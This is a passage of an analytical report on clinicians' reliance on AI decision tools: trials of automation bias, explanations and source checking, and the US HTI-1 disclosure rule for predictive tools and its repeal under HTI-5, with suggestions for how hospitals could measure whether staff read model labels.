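Adjusting the displayed risk to offset how people misjudge probabilities would be hard to justify in a hospital. Because people tend to give small risks too much weight, the screen might show 12% when the true risk is 20%. A doctor who sees 12% might make a better decision, but might also repeat the wrong figure to the patient or compare it with a published guideline. Clinicians who often work with risks may also distort them less than the public does. It's safer to show the true risk and print the recommended action beside the threshold, so that the decision depends less on how the clinician perceives the percentage.

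The experiment suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume that correcting a model's scores or adding a calibration sentence to its label will improve clinicians' decisions, though it gives no reason to leave a model badly calibrated.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

Another approach is to ask clinicians to think about whether the AI is right. In the study by Sakamoto and colleagues, 20 physicians in Japan each diagnosed 20 written cases, with up to three minutes for each. They could see an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, which included the correct one in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to consider and then state whether the correct diagnosis was on the list. Those ten diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

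What the physicians believed about the lists is more informative:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians who judged the lists thought the diagnosis was there in 151 of 200 judgments, although it was there in only 100. They were right about 87% of the lists that included the diagnosis but only 36% of those that didn't. When they were asked afterwards how accurate they expected the system to be, their typical answer was 72.5%, compared with 45% among physicians who hadn't had to judge the lists. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that judging the lists made physicians more skeptical.

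When the physicians judged the list correctly, they diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that calibrating trust more precisely could improve diagnosis. But good diagnosis may instead lead to good judgments about the AI, because a physician who has worked out the diagnosis can check whether it is on the list.

The physicians were not told how accurate the system was, but Sakamoto and colleagues plan to provide this information in their next trial. A label could have told them in one line that "the correct diagnosis is on about half of these lists." This might have corrected the physicians' general overconfidence, though it wouldn't have shown them which lists to doubt. The study tested something close to a warning such as "Consider whether the AI is right" and found no evidence that it works.

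### Training and nudges

General education about AI doesn't seem to be enough protection either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free advice or advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the advice, and those who received the flawed version scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no comparison group of untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

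*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, reports a later trial that tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. As with a label, physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models.

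Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning against an expert rubric. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the strongest evidence so far that information about an AI tool's reliability can improve what physicians do, because the trial was randomized and measured their reasoning instead of their opinions.

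The trial is much weaker evidence for a label. Everyone in the treatment group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't show which helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since it could distinguish a sound recommendation from a flawed one, which a fixed label can't do.

The mix of cases also matters, because half had planted errors, presumably a far higher share than physicians meet at work. If the nudge simply made physicians warier, they might score 20 points higher on each flawed case and 5 points lower on each sound one. With equal numbers of both, the average gain would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. If only one case in ten were flawed, the same physicians would score 2.5 points *lower* on average. Separate scores for flawed and sound cases would show whether the nudge had this effect.

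A hospital that wanted to use such a traffic light should therefore test it on its usual mix of cases. The label could then give the results, for example (with invented figures), "Of 100 green recommendations, 4 were wrong; of 100 red ones, 45 were wrong." Without such results, physicians would have to guess how far to trust the light, as they did with the original tool.

The wording of an alert may also matter. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people what to do biased their decisions more than describing the evidence did. "High risk of sepsis: examine the patient" is therefore probably safer than "Start antibiotics", particularly when four in five alerts are false.

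### Explanations, fact-checks and citations

Many tools explain their output to build trust. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested AI explanations with 457 hospital clinicians, using both accurate and biased models. Summarizing this work, Sakamoto and colleagues write that biased AI made physicians' diagnoses less accurate and that explanations didn't solve the problem. Hussain and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

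A newer approach, atomic fact-checking, breaks an AI tool's answer into individual claims so that each can be checked separately. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) report that it increased trust in recommendations about cancer treatment in a randomized trial with 356 clinicians.

This rise in trust doesn't show on its own that the trust was better placed. If the recommendations were good and clinicians had been too skeptical, more trust would be an improvement. But a recommendation can be wrong even when every claim in it is true. It might correctly describe a drug's benefits and the guideline that supports it, but omit that this patient's kidneys can't tolerate the drug. Each claim would pass the check, which might reassure a clinician and make them less likely to notice the omission. To learn whether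 the trust is well placed, researchers need to compare how clinicians respond to right and wrong recommendations whose claims all passed the check.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) made nearly that comparison with a similar aid. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw an AI tool's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

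The overall result looks good, but a supporting source made physicians more willing to accept the tool's answer whether it was right or wrong:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: physician corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

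When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They kept it in the other 35%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 17% to 53%. The physicians also decided for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so some may have judged a source more favorably because they already found the answer convincing. No physicians saw the answers without sources, so the study doesn't show how much difference the sources made.

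Still, the physicians' strategy was mostly sensible. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought at least one source supported the tool's answer, that answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Without the tool, physicians were right 70.8% of the time, though on a somewhat larger set of questions. Someone who follows the tool when a source seems to support its answer, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, should therefore do well on average. In the table, physicians who saw a supporting source changed 93 answers from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong.

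A general warning to distrust the tool could therefore do more harm than good, because it might prevent some of the 93 corrections as well as some of the 15 mistakes. But physicians also need to know that checking the sources doesn't catch every error. Going by the percentages, the tool answered 24 of the 192 questions wrong, and 11 of those answers came with a source that seemed to support them.

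A label could present these results in a way that physicians can apply to each answer: "When a cited source seemed to support the answer, 93 of 100 answers were right. When none did, 66 of 100 were right." It could add that sources seemed to support nearly half of the wrong answers. Nobody has tested whether these sentences would help physicians stick with their own right answers more often. Chanda and colleagues' design would suit such a test because it records what each physician thought before seeing the AI's answer.

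## Whether clinicians use the labels, and the US rule that required them

In most of these experiments, researchers showed participants the information, whereas clinicians on a ward have to open the label themselves. The best chance to learn whether they do came in January 2025, when a US rule began to require label-like information for predictive tools in certified health record software. The agency that wrote the rule is now repealing the requirement, partly because it has seen no evidence that anyone looked at the information.

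### What the rule required

The agency is the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that sets the standards for certifying health record software. It published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024 (ONC, 2024). Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare program that affects their payments, so nearly all hospitals have it.

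ONC had required some information about the sources behind simpler decision tools since 2012. HTI-1 added a much longer list of items, called source attributes, for predictive tools, meaning those that learn patterns from training data. There are 31 source attributes in nine groups, up from 14 attributes in the original proposal, according to Akin's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* (2024).

The requirement covered tools that a vendor supplied as part of its certified software. According to ONC's certification guide, *Decision support interventions*, these tools included another company's model if the vendor had explicitly offered its customers the means to use it. The rule didn't cover a model that a hospital built and connected by itself, so Duke presumably didn't have to provide the attributes for its own sepsis model.

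Fourteen of the 31 attributes describe the tool's output, purpose, improper uses and training data, and the other 17 concern testing, fairness and maintenance. The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), let the software mark information as "not available" for 11 of those 17.

| What the attributes cover | Number | Could the software show "not available"? |
|---|---|---|
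| How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias | 2 | No |
| Validity and fairness on data from the same source as the training data | 2 | No |
| How, and how often, someone monitors validity and fairness | 2 | No |
| Who tested the model on outside data, where, how and on which patients | 4 | Yes |
| Validity and fairness on outside data | 2 | Yes |
| Validity and fairness on local data | 2 | Yes |
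| Studies of the tool's effect on patients | 1 | Yes |
| How, and how often, the developer updates and corrects the model | 2 | Yes |

The listed attributes refer only to "validity" and "fairness" and don't name any specific measure, such as calibration, the AUC or the PPV. A vendor could therefore give an AUC and a comparison between patient groups, both from its own test data, and mark the results for all other patients as unavailable, leaving nurses with no figure for their own ward.

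It was still sensible to allow blanks, because a vendor can't report a test that nobody has done, and a hospital committee can see from a blank what to ask about. But a clinician who opened such a page and found the local results missing would have had little reason to open another.

### Who could see it, and how many clicks away

The regulation required access for "a limited set of identified users", which didn't have to include every nurse and doctor. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC said that all clinicians could have access, and advised them to tell their leaders and software vendors, "show me the source attributes!" That advice suggests that clinicians weren't already being shown the information.

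The rule also didn't set how many clicks away the information could be. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, lists "direct display, drill down, or link out" as the permitted routes. A vendor could therefore put the text beside the score, several menus below it, or on a separate website. A nurse with a new alert would probably use the text only if it were beside the score or very few menus below it.

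The rule made vendors write the information down but did not ensure that the people who respond to alerts would see it. In O'Neill's terms, it required disclosure but left vendors and hospitals to do most of the work of making the information accessible.

### The case for repeal

ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the requirement on 29 December 2025, when it was almost a year old. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposal for a rule known as HTI-5, begins its argument by citing software vendors' report that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes during care.

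ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no publicly available evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator has accessed, recorded, or modified" an attribute. It had also seen no public evidence that the requirement had improved care, for example by leading a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or to test one on local data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals and clinicians decide whether to use a tool.

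ONC had estimated in HTI-1 that disclosure could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose models that caught more cases. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC said that as of December 2025 it had found no research showing that disclosure had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI, and it concluded that the benefits weren't appearing.

ASTP/ONC might well have proposed the repeal even if clinicians had been reading the attributes every day, because it also had other reasons. Vendors complained that the requirements applied to certified record software but not to similar tools sold by other technology companies. The agency also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

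### No count of views

The statement about doctors, nurses and administrators refers only to public evidence, which was never likely to exist. The software had to let people access, record and modify the information, but ASTP/ONC's account of the requirement doesn't mention any duty to count how often they did so or publish the result. A hospital might have logged thousands of views without anyone outside knowing.

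Vendors can produce this kind of figure. The same proposal cites their test reports for 2024 on a feature for reconciling medication lists. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, and clinicians on Oracle Health's software had rejected 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. ASTP/ONC treated this heavy use as a reason to drop the requirement for that feature, since vendors would keep it anyway, but it also treated the lack of any evidence that source attributes were used as a reason to drop theirs.

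The 2024 reports couldn't have settled the matter, because the attributes became mandatory only in 2025. Later reports may not help much either, because the final version of HTI-5 requires vendors to report results from such tests only for certain data-exchange interfaces.

Showing that clinicians don't use the attributes would require knowing how many had the chance to. Suppose a hospital checked its logs and found that none of the 300 clinicians who had received alerts had ever opened the attributes. A rough upper limit for the true share who open them is 3 divided by 300, or 1%, so the hospital could fairly conclude that almost nobody reads them. ASTP/ONC had only an absence of reports from an unknown number of hospitals, none of which had to report anything.

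It is quite plausible that few clinicians open the attributes during care. Clinicians told Mingels and colleagues that they lacked time, and people who ignore an alert are unlikely to look up the model's training data. The stronger claim, that no administrator in the country had opened a single attribute, is hard to believe if taken literally.

The vendors' report deserves some weight because they know their users. But they pay to write and update the attributes, so they had a financial interest in what they reported. Their trade group, the EHR Association, wrote the letter that ASTP/ONC cites in April 2025, when the requirement was three and a half months old. Vendors had more experience with the shorter list for simpler tools. That experience may have shaped their view, but it is weak evidence of whether a doctor would open a page about a sepsis model that keeps raising false alarms.

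Low use would also have more than one explanation. If a hospital gave access only to its informatics team, no nurse could have opened the attributes. If it put them four menus deep, the number of views would depend on that placement as much as on nurses' interest. A hospital would have to record who could see the label and where, as well as how often it was viewed, to tell whether clinicians didn't want it or couldn't easily find it.

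### Whether a year was long enough

A year is more than enough time to find out whether clinicians click on a link, and for a heavily used sepsis tool, a month of logs might be enough.

That is much too short a time to find out whether patients benefit. For the savings in the HTI-1 estimate to appear, a hospital would have to read the attributes, notice that its sepsis model was weak, find a better one, run it silently and switch. Researchers would then need enough patients to measure a difference, and time to publish it. Hospitals used the second version of Epic's sepsis model for about three years before a large independent test appeared. By that standard, a study of the source attributes published by December 2025 would have been very quick.

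Eight months after the requirement began, more than 100 organizations still had the first version of Epic's model, which does count in ASTP/ONC's favor. If disclosure was going to lead hospitals to switch to better models, these were obvious candidates. But the attributes may have given them little reason to switch, because Epic's own AUCs for the first version were respectable and the rule let vendors leave the results from outside data blank. The organizations may also have had practical reasons for not switching, such as the work of adjusting and testing the new version.

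### Whether committees were the real readers

Defenders of the source attributes usually concede that nurses and doctors seldom read them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the final rule, reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters argued that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. These teams could use the attributes as evidence before a tool went live, and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's results.

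ONC's original estimate supports this reading, because ONC expected the savings to come from hospitals selecting more accurate tools. A committee makes that selection, and a physician who gets a sepsis alert can't switch to a different model.

If committees are the readers, click counts should be low. Take the invented hospital from earlier, which gets 1,500 sepsis alerts a year. If six committee members each open the attributes twice a year, the log will show 12 views, or fewer than one for every 100 alerts. Yet the committee might use what it read in those 12 views to decide whether staff receive the alerts at all. Members who read a printed copy in a meeting wouldn't appear in the log.

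But the argument has two weaknesses. First, ASTP/ONC's statement included administrators and specifically mentioned things a committee would do, such as removing an untested algorithm. Second, defenders could have answered the statement with a handful of examples, but there are none in the California attorney general's press release, TechTarget's summary of the hospital association's letter, or Nonalgorithmic. Hospitals may have unpublished examples, but so far the case for committees as readers also rests on what seems likely.

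The other weakness is that a committee doesn't need the information to be inside the health record. It could work just as well from a document the vendor sends on request. So the argument supports a duty to disclose, but not HTI-1's requirements about what users of the software could see and edit. ONC could have dropped those requirements and, for instance, had vendors post the 31 answers on a public web page. That would also have let small hospitals compare products before talking to a salesperson.

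### What hospitals, vendors, radiologists and California wanted

The proposal drew more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. That total covers the whole proposal, including plans to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, so it doesn't measure how strongly people felt about source attributes.

The American Hospital Association supported the general aim of cutting duplicate requirements but asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion unchanged. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that without standard disclosures, the work of vetting AI would fall on health care providers. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) summarizes these objections.

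Their concern about duplication is reasonable. A vendor can answer 31 questions once and give every customer the same answers. If 700 hospitals have to ask separately, the vendor may answer some of the questions 700 times, and each hospital needs someone who knows what to ask. A large academic center has such people, but a rural hospital with one part-time informatics nurse probably doesn't, and it has less bargaining power if the vendor declines to answer.

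In *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency*, the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that federal and state law prohibit health care providers from discriminating, and that providers will find it much harder to comply if they don't know how developers built and tested a tool.

The press release mentions a 2019 study that found racial bias in a widely used algorithm. The algorithm predicted patients' future costs, and hospitals used it to find the patients with the greatest health needs. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A label entry such as "predicts cost, not illness" would have given a careful committee a strong clue to the bias, but the researchers needed patients' records to prove and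 measure it.

Vendors wanted the requirements removed. Their trade group called it "simply unacceptable" to impose strict rules on makers of certified record software but not on other companies in the same market. This complaint is fair, but it could equally justify extending the rules to those companies. ASTP/ONC replied that the limits of its legal authority had made it harder to set a single policy for similar technologies.

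Not all clinicians' organizations sided with the hospitals. The Radiological Society of North America supported the repeal, though it named four disclosures it considered useful. The radiologists were thinking about someone reading a scan, who needs to know what a tool tends to miss, while the hospitals were thinking about the people who buy the tool and are responsible for it. HTI-1 used the same 31-item list for both groups, and a list that long suits a committee much better than a radiologist with many scans to read.

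### The final rule

ONC published the final version of HTI-5 on 28 October 2026. In the opening of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presents it as a way to "reduce burden on health IT developers" and promote innovation, and argues that developers will have more time for providers' specific needs. Most of the decision support changes take effect on 28 December 2026, so the source attributes will have been mandatory for just under two years.

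The comments made a large difference elsewhere. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and kept all the privacy and security criteria. But it went ahead with the source attributes. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* sets out what disappears from the decision support criterion:

- the duty to support source attributes, for predictive tools and for the simpler, guideline-based ones;
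- the duty to let users see and change them;
- the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

Removing the first of these also removes part of what ONC has required since 2012. From 28 December, certification will no longer require vendors to show even the publication behind a guideline-based alert.

ONC's stated reasons changed little after the comments. As Nonalgorithmic summarizes them, the reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but did not keep a shorter list.

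The reply about the FDA applies only to tools that the FDA reviews. Nonalgorithmic notes that many of the decision support tools inside health records fall outside the agency's review of medical devices. ONC has therefore handed responsibility for those tools to an agency that doesn't examine them.

ONC also answered the broader complaint that deregulation moves costs from vendors to hospitals. It said the costs of removed functions are "likely included in the costs that customers currently pay", according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC added that if vendors charge for a function separately, customers will at least be able to see its price.

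However, ONC assumes in its economic analysis that vendors will invest their savings in new technology instead of lowering prices. If they do, a hospital will pay its vendor about as much as before and also pay for its own vetting. The health department expects the whole rule to save about $1.55 billion, but that total includes many changes unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost.

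The requirement could return in some form. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in later rules, including the next one, HTI-6, which the health department could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether those rules would include any new duty to disclose.

ONC explains that developers don't have to remove a function when the certification requirement for it ends, so many of the pages will probably stay up after 28 December. The danger is that nobody will update them. A page from 2025 that describes an outdated version of a sepsis model looks exactly like a current page, and may be worse than no page. A hospital should ask which pages the vendor will maintain, and hide or date-stamp the others.

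### What hospitals can still rely on

The most direct replacement is the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic suggests making the 31 attributes a contract term and requiring them again with every model update. A hospital could also improve on the federal list by naming the measures that the rule left open, such as sensitivity, PPV and a calibration plot, and by requiring a reason for each "not available". The contract could also guarantee the hospital's right to test the model and publish the results.

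Existing contracts also need review, because one that requires only "certified" software will guarantee the hospital less after 28 December than it did at signing.

The main federal duties left for tools outside the FDA's authority come from anti-discrimination law, and they apply to the hospital or doctor, not the vendor. Under a 2024 rule based on the Affordable Care Act, providers that receive federal health funding must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. These duties began in May 2025. HTI-1 made it easy to identify such tools, because several of the source attributes covered the use of this data. Hospitals will now have to get that information some other way. The anti-discrimination rule also doesn't require anyone to state how accurate a tool is, so a model that was equally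 inaccurate for everyone could comply.

The FDA can require adequate labeling for software that counts as a medical device. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends describing a model's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations to users and includes an example model card. FDA guidance, draft or final, is not binding, though a company seeking clearance has good reason to follow it. But Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation in 2016, broadly where clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

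The European Union is taking the opposite course, but slowly. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require providers of high-risk AI to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. The requirement was originally due to apply to many medical devices that contain AI from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to August 2028. European device law already requires instructions for use, but US hospitals can't count on receiving the European version.

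The AI Act's instructions are for "deployers", which in health care usually means the hospital. This audience is closer to the one the commenters had in mind than to Duke's. None of these laws requires a page for the nurse who answers the alert. Hospitals that want one will have to write it themselves, as Duke did before any rule existed.

### What a hospital could log

A hospital could measure for itself whether people read its labels, and the task is mostly choosing the right denominator. Suppose 250 clinicians at the invented hospital respond to its 1,500 sepsis alerts each year, and 75 of those clinicians open the label once. The label is then opened for 5% of alerts, but by 30% of clinicians. The second figure is fairer for a warning such as "Do not use after a first episode of sepsis", because a doctor who remembers it doesn't need to read it again.

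The hospital should therefore keep separate counts for separate questions:

| Question | What to record | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Do clinicians ever read the label? | Each person's first view, with date and role | Clinicians who had access and received an alert |
| Do they consult it when unsure? | Views within ten minutes of an alert | All alerts |
| Do they notice changes? | Views in the month after a new version | Clinicians who used the old version |
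| Does the committee use it? | Reviews in which an entry changed the decision | All tools reviewed |

Counts of label views need to exclude those by the vendor's staff and the hospital's own software testers, as well as views that last one second, which are probably accidental. The hospital should tell staff what it records and why, and publish only totals, because nurses who suspect that managers are checking whether they read the label may open it only so that managers see they did.

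A survey asking clinicians whether they've read the label is a weaker substitute, because people misremember and many will be reluctant to admit that they've never looked. A survey works better for testing what clinicians know. Asking "Does the sepsis model use clinical notes?" would show whether they know the most basic facts about the model, however they learned them.

If few clinicians open the label, the hospital can test whether the link's location is the reason. It could show the link beside the score to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and keep it in a menu for the rest. If 35% of the first group and 4% of the second open the label within three months, the menu was the main obstacle. If both figures are near 4%, clinicians probably don't want the label, and the hospital should put the one or two most important facts in the alert itself.

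Committee use is harder to log, but hospitals can audit it more easily because committees keep minutes. A hospital could go through the minutes for every tool its committee considered in 2025 and 2026 and count how often a source attribute led the committee to reject the tool, add a warning or order a local test. If ten hospitals did this, they would produce either the kind of public evidence that ASTP/ONC couldn't find or good reason to think it doesn't exist.

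Before 28 December, hospitals should save dated copies of the attributes for the tools they use, and ask their vendors for any record of who has opened those attributes since January 2025. A committee that reviews new tools in 2027 can compare vendors' responses before and after the repeal by noting how many of the 31 answers each vendor supplies, how long the vendor takes and which questions it declines to answer. If the answers arrive as promptly as before, the requirement was adding little for that hospital. The hospital will have lost useful information if vendors start refusing to describe their training data or their outside tests.
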